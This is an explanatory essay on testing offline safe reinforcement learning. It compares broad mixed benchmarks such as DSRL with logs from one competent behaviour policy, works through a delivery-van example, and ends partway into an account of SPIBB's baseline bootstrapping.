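# Evaluating offline safe reinforcement learning on data from reasonably good but suboptimal behaviour

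## Background: learning a safe policy from recorded behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical reward. The program usually learns by acting, observing what follows, and adjusting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) formulates the offline version as learning the best policy possible from a fixed dataset of past decisions, before anyone runs that policy. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which the finished policy must keep under a limit. This approach is attractive for driving, medicine and factory control, where trial and error can hurt people.

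Suppose a delivery firm has recordings of a thousand trips by one of its drivers. He is competent and rarely comes near an accident, but he hesitates at roundabouts, sits behind lorries he could overtake, and sometimes brakes late. The firm wants to train a program using only these recordings, and the program must drive the van better than he does while staying within a risk limit the firm has set.

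### The constrained problem

At each moment the van is in some state s (its position and speed, the vehicles around it) and the driver takes an action a (steering, throttle, brake). A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Driving one trip under a policy produces a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of states and actions, with a reward and a cost at every step. The reward might be metres of progress along the route, and the cost might be 1 for every second spent dangerously close to another vehicle. Summing each over the trip gives the total reward R(τ) and the total cost C(τ).

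A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of these pieces and the probabilities with which one state leads to the next. With a cost limit κ, the objective is to

maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where E is the average over trips driven under π. The highest average reward that any policy can earn while meeting the limit is the constrained optimum. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this objective for DSRL, the standard benchmark, whose 38 tasks include simulated driving. They report a policy's normalised cost, which is essentially its average cost per episode divided by κ, so that a value above 1 breaks the constraint.

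The limit applies to the average cost, so individual trips can exceed it. If κ is 10, a policy whose trips alternate between costs of 0 and 20 meets the limit exactly, although half its trips reach twice the limit. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, point out that an expected-cost limit does not address violations at individual states. They instead use state-wise safety, meaning that wherever some policy could avoid every future violation, the learned policy must avoid them too. A policy can meet the average limit and still fail this much stricter requirement.

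### Distribution shift

The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, whose actions the dataset records. Here it is the driver. A program can copy him, which is called behaviour cloning, but then it copies his hesitation too. To do better, it must act differently, so it has to estimate what would have happened if, for example, he had overtaken the lorry. He never did, so the recordings don't show the result. Levine and colleagues consider this the central difficulty of the field. The program fits its estimates to one distribution of states and actions and then relies on them under another, a mismatch called distribution shift.

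Part of the trouble is that a small steering error puts the van in a state the driver never visited, where the program's choices are less reliable and the next error comes sooner. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a bound for a program that learns from perfect action labels. Over a trip of H steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow with H² times the error rate. It grows only with H times the error rate if the program can collect correct labels for the states its own driving leads to. Leaving out constants, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps gives 100 mistakes in the worst case without those extra labels, and 1 with them.

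Actions cause a less obvious problem during training. Many methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow if the van takes action a in state s. They train it by moving Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the recorded reward plus the current estimate for the next state and the action the new policy would take there. If the driver never did anything similar in such a state, there are no data to correct that estimate, and it may be far too high. Training also pushes the policy to choose actions with high estimates, so it drifts towards actions whose values are overestimated. An online learner would try the overtaking manoeuvre, get a poor result and correct the estimate. An offline learner cannot do this, so the inflated value feeds into the targets for earlier states and the errors accumulate.

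Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which this happened. As training went on, the learned policy's actual return on a simulated running robot first rose and then fell sharply. More data did not generally prevent the fall, so they distinguish it from ordinary overfitting.

Errors in cost run the other way, because a method that searches all possible actions for the least hazardous one tends to pick an action whose hazard it has underestimated, as Keswani and colleagues note. Errors in cost are also harder to tolerate than errors in reward. Adding 5 to every policy's estimated reward doesn't change which policy ranks highest, but subtracting 5 from every estimated cost can make an unsafe policy appear safe. If the limit is 10, a policy whose true cost is 14 passes with an estimate of 9. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *COptiDICE* about off-policy evaluation,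 which means estimating a new policy's reward or cost from recorded data alone. Their method therefore keeps an upper bound on the estimated cost under the limit, rather than the estimate itself.

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. Keswani and colleagues add this to the problem as the constraint D(π‖πβ) ≤ ε, where πβ is the behaviour policy, D measures how far the two policies differ, and ε is the largest difference allowed. However, the behaviour policy and every policy near it may be much worse than the best policy that could be learned from the data. The quality and safety of the recorded behaviour therefore strongly affect how much a method can gain by staying close to it and how much risk the method takes on by moving away.

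### The cost-reward plot

Logs can be compared by plotting each recorded trajectory as a point, with its total cost on the horizontal axis and its total reward on the vertical axis. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), published by the group behind DSRL earlier the same year, uses this plot. Trajectories on or to the left of a vertical line at κ are within the limit. The upper edge of the points shows the highest recorded reward at each cost. If that edge rises to the right, the trajectories with the most reward were also riskier, and if it is flat, the highest recorded reward did not increase with cost.

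Liu and colleagues summarise a log with one number, the highest reward among trips with cost at most κ minus the highest reward among trips with cost at least κ. When it is positive, the most rewarding trips in the log are safe, and a method that maximised reward and ignored cost would probably stay within the limit. When it is negative, the most rewarding trips are unsafe, and a good method has to forgo some of the reward found in the data. They conjecture that a problem gets harder as this number falls. Their experiments support this, since ordinary offline methods with no constraint found safe and rewarding policies when the number was large and did worse when it was smaller. So two logs from the same roads, with the same limit, can pose different problems. The number is only comparable within one task, so a driving log can't be compared with a robot arm log this way.

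Each point in the plot shows how one trip turned out, not how good the policy is. A trip with high reward and almost no cost may have started at five in the morning on an empty road. Liu and colleagues name such "lucky" starting conditions as a limitation of their measure. So the edge of the cloud of points is not the constrained optimum. It is too high if luck produced the top points, and too low if the best policy would combine habits that no single recorded trip combined.

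### What "reasonably good" can mean

Reasonably good data come from behaviour that meets or nearly meets the cost limit and earns much, but not all, of the reward attainable within it. Quite different logs fit this description. Suppose the limit is still 10 and the highest reward attainable within it is 100 per trip.

A careful driver might average a reward of 70 at a cost of 3. Copying him is already safe, so the remaining task is to use some of the unused cost allowance to gain more reward. Work on safe policy improvement starts from a similar situation. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) describe it in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* as a guarantee that, with high probability, the new policy outperforms a baseline policy assumed to be safe.

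A hasty driver might average a reward of 95 at a cost of 12, which is a normalised cost of 1.2. A policy that copies this driver faithfully breaks the constraint, so the method has to reduce the cost while keeping most of the reward. A method that only stays close to its data will look safe on the careful driver's log and unsafe on this one.

Or two drivers may share the van. One averages 60 at a cost of 2, the other 100 at a cost of 18, and they drive equally often. The log therefore averages 80 at a cost of 10, exactly on the limit, although neither driver performs close to that average. A method that favours the second driver's trips will be far over the limit, while favouring the first driver's will make it safe but slow.

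There is no agreed scale for "good" either. Researchers commonly grade a dataset by the behaviour policy's reward as a share of an expert policy's. A "medium" dataset has about a third of expert performance in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), about 50% in *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark meant to resemble industrial conditions, and about 75% in *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). These grades measure only reward, which can be badly misleading in a constrained problem, because half of what an unconstrained expert earns may be close to the most a safe policy could earn.

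### Quality and coverage

Driving logs differ in how well the recorded driver drove and in how many different things he did in how many different situations. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the first property, trajectory quality, as the average return of the recorded trajectories on a normalised scale. It measures the second, coverage, as the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. The study ran 6,750 training trials in six environments, none with a cost constraint. Behaviour cloning was competitive with the best offline methods when quality was high, while methods that did not restrict departures from the data needed high coverage.

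The averages are not enough to describe the data. Suppose a single steady driver also averages a reward of 80 at a cost of 10, like the two drivers who share a van. On the cost-reward plot, his trips form one tight cluster, while theirs form two clusters far apart. He does the same thing every time he meets the same roundabout in the same traffic. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) explains that data from a fixed rule like this has only one action for each state, which makes it very difficult to learn anything better. To beat the behaviour policy, a method needs records of actions that policy would not have taken, including bad ones. The shared log has two ways through the roundabout, so a method can compare them and might combine one driver's caution at junctions with the other's pace on the open road. But the shared log also contains a great many trips with a reward of 100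 and a cost of 18.

A better behaviour policy does not always produce a better dataset. *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports better results with data from policies at about 75% of the online agent's performance than with data from policies at about 90%, and attributes this largely to the greater diversity of the 75% data. The 90% data were narrow and still well short of expert level. Data from a true expert were also narrow, but their quality made up for the lack of coverage.

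Coverage may not always matter more than quality. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports a job-scheduling problem where performance depended on the data's coverage rather than its quality, but it attributes this to features of scheduling, including a reward at every step that exactly matches the final objective. Driving rewards are not guaranteed to match the objective this way. The paper adds that coverage and quality together still do not show whether the data are dense enough around the states a good policy would visit. Random steering, for example, produces a wide variety of actions, but nearly all of them in the firm's car park.

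### Why practice yields such data

Recorded behaviour is usually reasonably good, because operators do not let a poor policy run a plant or a car for long. Qin and colleagues observe that operators in production settings usually take conservative actions, following knowledge "passed from generation to generation", because random exploration is expensive and dangerous. The resulting logs are less diverse than those in the usual benchmarks, and often small, since only large streaming applications such as recommendation systems produce data in bulk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes production network logs as safe but conservative. In medicine the log would be the treatment histories of real patients, with their physicians' choices as the actions. Such logs have decent quality but thin coverage, especially near the accidents that the constraint is meant to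 prevent. A driver who almost never comes close to a collision leaves almost no record of what leads to one, so a method must estimate cost from very few examples in the situations where mistakes matter most.

Researchers who build test datasets can choose what goes into them. They can record one competent policy or a mix of a hundred, and they can delete the safe trips or the rewarding ones. These choices affect the results. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a large comparison of offline methods, found that subsets of benchmarks, each about as big as an established test suite, could produce sharply different rankings of the same algorithms. A firm with a thousand recorded trips by its own van driver therefore can't tell from a method's first place on a benchmark whether the method would do well on those trips. Which data should a method be tested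 on, and what can be concluded from the result?

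## The case for testing on broad mixtures of behaviour

Evaluations of offline safe reinforcement learning usually use a dataset that mixes many kinds of behaviour, from very cautious to reckless. Liu and colleagues built DSRL this way, and researchers still test new methods on it. There are good reasons for this practice, though it can look odd because no real driver would produce such a log.

### Why use a broad mixture

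Suppose the van firm's insurer cuts the cost limit from 10 to 5, or the firm relaxes it to 40 for a closed test track. The careful driver's trips nearly all cost about 3. A method that copies him passes at all three limits, so researchers can't tell from his log whether the method responds to the limit. Now suppose a broad dataset in which the best recorded trip earns 60 at a cost of 5, 75 at a cost of 10 and 100 at a cost of 40, so that the best policy is different at each limit. A method that always returns the same policy will be unsafe at the lowest limit or leave most of the allowance unused at the highest. Researchers can run all these tests on one dataset without collecting more data.

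There is also a theoretical reason to want variety. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, derive a bound on how far a learned policy's cost can exceed the limit, and to get it they assume that the log covers whatever the new policy will do. Write d^π(s, a) for the share of its time that a policy π spends in state s taking action a, and d^β(s, a) for the same share under the behaviour policy. They assume that there is a constant C with

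d^π(s, a) ≤ C · d^β(s, a) for every state and action.

Other things equal, their bound on the excess cost grows with √(C/N), where N is the number of recorded steps. Suppose a better policy would spend 5% of its time overtaking, and the driver spent 0.05% of his time doing so. Then C is at least 100, and the bound is at least ten times as large as it would be for a policy that drives exactly as he did. The firm would need at least 100 times as much data to bring the bound down to that level. If he never overtook, no finite C exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

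This is a worst-case result, and Yang and colleagues accept that such bounds can be loose, so a method may do better on narrow data than the theory guarantees. But the result explains why a researcher would want test data that include the actions a better policy would take.

A broad dataset also makes a failure easier to interpret. If a method trained on the careful driver's log earns no more reward than he did, the method may be weak, or the log may contain nothing better to learn from. If the log also contains hundreds of safe and rewarding trips by other drivers, and the method still produces an unsafe or overly cautious policy, the method is more likely to be at fault.

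A shared collection of datasets also makes results comparable across papers. Every group downloads the same files, so a group can't score higher just because it happened to collect better data. Groups can't compare results this way on a firm's private log, however realistic it is.

### How DSRL was put together

Liu and colleagues started with seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms that learn by acting in a simulator. Most of them add a penalty for cost to the reward and raise the penalty while the cost is over the limit. For each task, the team trained these algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the limit, and recorded the trajectories. Behaviour ranges from cautious under a low limit to risky under a high one. The team also varied the algorithm and its settings, and kept a minimum amount of randomness in the policies' actions because a policy might otherwise settle on one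 behaviour early and fail to adapt when the limit changed.

Liu and colleagues then merged all the recordings for a task and applied a density filter. Where many trajectories fall in the same region of the cost-reward plot, the filter discards some as redundant, and it leaves sparse regions unchanged. They also ran the filter during collection, because keeping every trajectory would have used too much memory. The remaining trajectories are spread much more evenly over the plot than the raw recordings were.

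The driving tasks are an exception to the first step. Liu and colleagues collected the driving data with a rule-based driver called the Intelligent Driver Model, which they set to many levels of aggressiveness. The robot data, by contrast, come from intermediate stages of several learning algorithms.

The 38 tasks come from three simulators:

- Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21. In 16 of them a point-shaped robot or a car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles around hazards. In the other five, simulated running, walking and swimming robots must obey a speed limit.
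- Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs between boundaries or follows a circle. Its episodes are shorter.
- MetaDrive, a driving simulator, supplies nine, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic. Collisions, leaving the road and speeding all add to the cost.

The datasets hold over 75,000 trajectories altogether, between 651 and 5,728 per task. Their breadth varies a lot between tasks, even within this one benchmark, because some extend much further past the cost limits than others. In one Safety-Gymnasium car task, recorded costs go up to 400, five times the loosest limit. In the Bullet car-running task they stop at 40, which is the loosest limit. At that setting every recorded trajectory is safe, so a method that copies the data is unlikely to exceed the limit.

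Using three simulators also mattered. The circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost identical definitions, but many methods that stayed safe in the Bullet version did poorly in the Safety-Gymnasium one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps.

### What the benchmark measures

Liu and colleagues propose judging a method on four levels, in order of importance. First, it should comply with the cost limit. Second, it should earn as much reward as it can within that limit. Third, it should generalise, by coping with suboptimal data and with situations the data don't cover. Fourth, it should be insensitive to outliers, such as dangerous trajectories that the log wrongly shows as safe and rewarding. The benchmark's main results concern the first two levels. For the other two, Liu and colleagues supply filters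 that delete or corrupt parts of the data.

They run every method at three cost limits: 10, 20 and 40 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium. At each limit they train with three random seeds and test each policy on 20 episodes. Each published number therefore averages 180 episodes across three different constraints, which makes it harder to claim that a policy "satisfies the constraint".

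The normalised cost is the one defined earlier. The normalised reward is

(R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min),

where R_π is the policy's average reward and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards recorded for the task. (The definition multiplies this by 100, but the published tables use a scale from 0 to 1.) The two constants belong to the task and not to the dataset, so the scale stays the same when a researcher filters the data.

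A reward of 0.6 may still be close to the best a safe policy can do, because the trajectory that set r_max may have been unsafe. Scores can also go slightly above 1 or well below 0, because a policy can do better than the best recorded trajectory or worse than the worst.

### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues compared seven methods. BC-All copies every trajectory, and BC-Safe copies only those whose cost is under the limit. CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, also imitates the data, but it labels each action with the reward and cost that followed, and is then given a high reward and an acceptable cost as targets. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add an adjustable penalty for cost to standard offline methods that stay near the recorded actions. CPQ treats actions missing from the data as unsafe. COptiDICE reweights the recorded states and actions towards those that a better policy would visit.

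These are the averages for each simulator, with the normalised reward first and the normalised cost second:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
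| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

BC-Safe, the simplest method that accounts for cost, is the only one whose average cost stays under the limit in all three simulators, but its rewards are low, especially in driving. CDT gets much higher rewards, and its average cost is very close to the limit, slightly over it in two simulators and under it in the third. The other methods that estimate costs and rewards are erratic. CPQ's average cost is almost three times the limit in Safety-Gymnasium, yet in MetaDrive it has almost no cost and a reward below that of the worst recorded trip, as a car that hardly moves would.

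Liu and colleagues attribute the swings to errors in the estimated cost, which make a policy too risky when the estimate is too low and too conservative when it is too high.

A single task can heavily influence an average. BCQ-Lag's cost on one running-robot task was 18 times the limit, and that task accounts for about a quarter of the method's Safety-Gymnasium average. Averages can also hide failures. BC-Safe exceeds the limit on seven of the 38 tasks in Liu and colleagues' full results, although they describe it as under the limit across all tasks.

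The results in this table depend on the mixture as well as the methods. BC-All's costs are two to three times the limit because it copies everything, and Liu and colleagues deliberately filled the datasets with trajectories far over the limit. The same method would be safe on the careful driver's log, so these costs don't show that plain imitation is unsafe in general. BC-Safe, by contrast, benefits from the mixture, since it can discard the unsafe trajectories and still have a varied set of safe ones left.

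Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of dataset size by training on smaller shares of each dataset. Most methods had lower costs when they received more data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were notably sensitive to the amount, while CDT held up well with little data. This supports using large datasets, at least to give each method a fair chance. It also means that a ranking obtained with thousands of trajectories might not hold for a firm with a few hundred.

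### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Methods have improved a good deal since then. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) present B2R, a relative of CDT, in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They test it on all 38 tasks with three cost limits, three seeds and 20 episodes, as in the original benchmark. They report that B2R keeps its average cost within the limit on 35 tasks and earns the highest reward of any safe method on 20. Its average reward and cost are 0.42 and 0.73 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.62 and 0.50 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and 0.72 and 0.62 in MetaDrive.

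The size of the improvement depends on the benchmark and the metric. In MetaDrive, B2R gets four times the reward of BC-Safe at a similar cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, it gets a reward of 0.42 against BC-Safe's 0.34 at almost the same cost, which is a modest gain for a much more elaborate method. B2R is safe on 35 tasks, compared with 31 for BC-Safe.

B2R also shows concretely how a method can use a broad dataset. When the limit is 10, CDT has to imitate trajectories labelled with a total cost of about 10, and there may be very few of them. Su and colleagues first delete every trajectory above the limit. They then relabel the rest so that each one appears to start with the full allowance. With κ as the limit, C(τ) as the trajectory's total cost and Ĉ_t as the cost still to come at step t, the new label is

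Ĉ′_t = Ĉ_t + κ − C(τ).

A trip with a total cost of 3 originally has labels that run from 3 down to 0. After relabelling, they run from 10 down to 7. The trip's actions don't change, but like every other safe trip, it now counts as an example of how to drive with an allowance of 10. The method therefore learns from all the safe trips, not only those with costs near the limit. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the data containing good safe trajectories and may perform worse where these are very rare.

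*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by lowering the cost limit. Its method, O3SRL, combines reward and cost into a single score and trains an ordinary offline method on it. During training, O3SRL repeatedly picks the weight on cost from a short list, using a rule that adapts to how each weight has performed. On the eight Bullet tasks with a limit of 5, half the lowest standard limit, O3SRL is safe on all eight, while the best competing methods, CAPS and FISOR, are each safe on six. On seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 10, also half the lowest standard limit, O3SRL is safe on six and exceeds the limit on the other, with a cost 1.31 times the limit.

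"Safe" here describes an average over three training runs. On the drone-running task, O3SRL's normalised cost is 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit. A firm that trains one policy and deploys it in a van would care about the third run, because its own policy could turn out that way.

Chemingui and colleagues also retested BC-Safe, the benchmark's most dependable method in 2023, at a cost limit of 5. Its average cost on the Bullet tasks was about 2.0, and it failed on seven of the eight tasks. At the standard limits of 10, 20 and 40, its average cost had been 0.82. The tasks and datasets were the same, so BC-Safe's earlier record was partly due to loose limits. The retest is also a good argument for broad data, because it required no new trajectories.

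LexiSafe trains a policy first to reduce cost and then to raise reward, while keeping it close to the behaviour policy. Yang and colleagues tested it on a subset of the DSRL tasks that they chose, and report fewer violations and better performance than other constrained methods. Some DSRL tasks are far easier than others, so without results on the remaining tasks, these findings can't be compared with a count such as 35 out of 38.

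### Are these numbers comparable?

The results are partly comparable. B2R's scores can be compared with the 2023 ones because the tasks and protocol are the same. Su and colleagues report suite averages for six older methods that match the 2023 averages to two decimal places, and they say that some of their baseline results come from the DSRL implementation.

O3SRL's record of eight out of eight can't be ranked against B2R's 35 out of 38, because the limits and the set of tasks differ. A normalised cost of 0.9, for example, is an actual cost of 4.5 at a limit of 5 but 72 at a limit of 80. Chemingui and colleagues also ran O3SRL at limits of 20 and 40 on four Bullet tasks, and it stayed safe throughout. On the drone-circle task, its reward rose from 0.49 at a limit of 5 to 0.65 at a limit of 40. There is no run at 10, however, so even these results don't fully match the standard protocol.

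Shared datasets still sometimes allow one group's results to test another group's explanation, which would be impossible if each group used its own private logs. B2R exceeds the cost limit on three tasks, including one in which the four-legged robot follows a circle. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to the datasets, where high-reward trajectories also have high costs and examples of precise, safe control are scarce. On the circle task, B2R earns a reward of 0.45 with a normalised cost of 1.36. O3SRL, trained on the same benchmark task, earns 0.48 with a cost that rounds to zero at a limit of 5, and a policy with almost no cost is also safe at any higher limit. The data for that task were therefore sufficient to learn a safe policy with a similar reward. Su and colleagues' explanation might still hold for the other two tasks, which Chemingui and colleagues did not include.

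### What the density filter takes out

The main objection is that real logs don't contain such a broad mixture of behaviour. A firm records the policy it uses, which does roughly the same thing every day, so the recordings cluster in one part of the cost-reward plot. The density filter treats these clustered recordings as redundant.

Suppose the firm's log has 1,000 trips. In 900 of them the driver behaves as usual, with an average cost of 3. The other 100 are scattered across the plot and have an average cost of 12, because of bad weather, an unfamiliar route or a replacement driver. The average cost of the whole log is 3.9, within the limit of 10. A filter that keeps only 20 trips from the crowded region and all of the scattered ones leaves 120 trips with an average cost of 10.5, which is over the limit. The usual behaviour falls from 90% of the data to 17%. BC-All would most likely be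 safe if trained on the original log, but would probably break the limit if trained on the filtered one.

The filter also removes information. When a driver does the same thing on 900 trips, a method can estimate the cost of that behaviour precisely and distinguish ordinary trips from unusual ones. After filtering, it has 20 ordinary trips and 100 unusual ones.

Another difficulty is that the filter spreads out results, which doesn't guarantee a spread of behaviour. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks where a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push objects, some of the high-reward, low-cost trajectories come from the lucky starts mentioned earlier. Few trajectories fall in that part of the plot, so the filter keeps the lucky ones but removes some of the typical trajectories by the same policy, which raises the share of lucky trajectories in the dataset. This should matter less in the Bullet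 and speed-limit tasks, which Liu and colleagues describe as largely deterministic.

The way the data was collected is also somewhat circular. To fill the risky side of the plot, Liu and colleagues let algorithms learn by trial and error and incur costs far above the limit. This is harmless in a simulator, but offline learning is meant to avoid doing it with a real van, and a firm that could accept the risk might not need an offline method.

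Liu and colleagues say they would welcome real-world datasets, and their design suggests a reply to these complaints. A researcher can filter a broad dataset down to a narrower one, but can't add unrecorded trips to a narrow one. The filters they supply are deterministic, so two groups can agree on the settings and get the same narrower dataset. Some real logs are also mixtures. A firm with 200 drivers has some who are timid, some who are hasty and a few who are unsafe. DSRL is more realistic for that firm, although the drivers' habits would still concentrate the data in some regions and leave others nearly empty.

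A defender could add that a benchmark is for comparing algorithms and needn't imitate any particular company. They could also argue that if a method can't find a safe policy when the data contain plenty of good examples, there is little reason to expect it to find one with fewer.

I accept most of this reply, but not its last step. BC-All fails badly on the broad mixtures but would be safe on the careful driver's log, so failure with broad data doesn't imply failure with narrow data. Success with broad data doesn't imply success with narrow data either. BC-Safe and B2R both begin by deleting unsafe trajectories, which works well when a wide choice of safe ones is left. On the hasty driver's log, where the average cost is 12 against a limit of 10, they might have to delete most of the data.

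Filtering the dataset doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a researcher tries to reproduce the careful driver's data by keeping only the DSRL trajectories with moderate reward and low cost. These trajectories would fall in the same part of the plot as his trips, but they would come from several algorithms trained under different cost limits, and those algorithms may have reached the same result in quite different ways. A method could still compare those ways, which it couldn't do with the careful driver's own log.

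## The case for testing on data from one competent policy

The other obvious choice is the careful driver's own log. A researcher records one competent policy, gives each method only that recording, and checks whether the result beats the recorded policy without breaking the cost limit. This matches the decision an operator faces. The van firm already has a driver and will keep him unless the program does better, so it has no use for a ranking of methods that all drive worse than he does.

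*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso et al., 2023) notes that where a reliable policy already exists, a learner must at least match it before being used. A bad replacement can also be hard to undo. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that a company may run a policy on many devices that it can't patch quickly, and that the results of a farming or medical decision may take years to appear.

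Testing on a broad mixture of data doesn't show whether a firm can improve on its existing policy, because the mixture contains no such policy to compare against, and DSRL's normalised reward doesn't measure improvement over one.

### NeoRL

The NeoRL benchmark follows this idea closely, although it has no cost constraint. For each task, Qin and colleagues trained an online algorithm until it stopped improving and saved its policies along the way. They called the best policy the expert and chose policies with about 25%, 50% and 75% of its return for the "low", "medium" and "high" levels. At each level, three policies with similar returns, rather than a single policy, produced the training data. In every domain except a simulated industrial plant, they added noise to 20% of the actions, because real demonstrations are noisy.

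They also controlled the amount of data, providing datasets of 99, 999 and 9,999 trajectories for most tasks. The 51 datasets cover three simulated robots, the industrial plant, stock trading and energy storage in buildings.

Qin and colleagues compared six offline methods with behaviour cloning. The offline method failed to beat behaviour cloning in 153 of the 306 comparisons. Only CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't support, was significantly better than cloning in a statistical test on the average ranks. The methods mostly date from 2019 and 2020, so the results are more useful as evidence about this way of testing than about current methods.

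Even these results are better than a firm could expect, because the team chose each method's settings by running the candidate policies in the simulator, which a firm can't do with a real van. When the team instead used offline estimates to choose among policies for a walking robot, the top-ranked policy scored 0.09 on average, on a scale where the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1. A random pick would have scored 0.43.

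### Taking the noise out of the baseline

Noise in the recorded actions makes the behaviour policy easier to beat. On the hopping robot's "high" level, the recorded policy earned 1,551, but the same policy without the noise earned 2,294. CQL, trained on 99 trajectories, earned 2,207, which is 42% more than the recorded policy but less than the noise-free one. The operator runs the noise-free policy, so switching to CQL would have lost reward.

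Qin and colleagues therefore argue for comparing methods with the deterministic version of the behaviour policy. Behaviour cloning can come close to that version because random variations in the recorded actions tend to average out. With 999 trajectories, it earned 2,354 on the same robot, 52% more than the recorded policy, without learning anything new about hopping.

Changing the baseline reduces the number of wins. These are the counts for three of the methods over the 51 datasets. PLAS restricts a policy to actions that resemble the recorded ones. MB-PPO trains a policy inside a simulator learned from the data, here with a penalty for moving away from a cloned policy.

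| Method | Beats the recorded policy | Beats its deterministic version |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 48 (94%) | 45 (88%) |
| MB-PPO with penalty | 40 (78%) | 33 (65%) |
| PLAS | 37 (73%) | 31 (61%) |

CQL's total falls only slightly, but CQL beat the deterministic policy on all 34 of the "low" and "medium" datasets and on only 11 of the 17 "high" ones.

MOPO, which also learns a simulator and penalises uncertain predictions, shows a much larger reversal. On the running robot's "low" data, it earned between 4,760 and 5,059, the best return of any method at all three dataset sizes, while the deterministic policy earned 3,195. On the "high" data, it earned between 1,335 and 2,857, compared with 9,020 for the deterministic policy. Qin and colleagues suggest that better data can be less diverse, which biases the learned simulator. An operator with a good controller who had seen only the results on poor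 data would have picked MOPO and ended up with a much worse controller.

The firm cannot run a deterministic version of a human driver. A cloned policy that always takes the driver's most likely action is a reasonable substitute, and any more elaborate method should have to beat it.

### Safe policy improvement

Research on safe policy improvement turns "at least as good as the current policy" into a precise requirement. Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, and π_b for the baseline, which is the behaviour policy that produced the log. The new policy π must satisfy

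Pr( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The new policy's reward must be no more than ζ below the baseline's, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the careful driver averages 70, ζ is 2 and δ is 0.05, the firm can be 95% confident that the new policy averages at least 68. Laroche and colleagues take the probability over the environments that could have produced the data. A method that returns the driver's policy always meets the requirement, so researchers also have to measure how much a method improves on the baseline.

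A method could meet the requirement by optimising freely once it had seen every action often enough in every state. Laroche and colleagues give a sufficient number of observations for each pair of a state and an action:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log(2·S·A·2^S / δ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. One of their test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four moves, where V is 1 and γ is 0.95. With ζ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, N comes to about 8 million for each of the 100 pairs. No log from a single careful driver will contain 8 million examples of everything he avoids doing.

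### How SPIBB works

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues propose, deals with this shortage by copying the baseline where data are scarce. The user sets a minimum count, and SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for any action with fewer examples than that in a given state. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum.

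Suppose the log contains 1,000 arrivals at one roundabout, and the minimum count is 100.

| Action | Count | Driver's probability | Estimated value | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a large gap | 550 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Take a medium gap | 400 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| Take a small gap | 50 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

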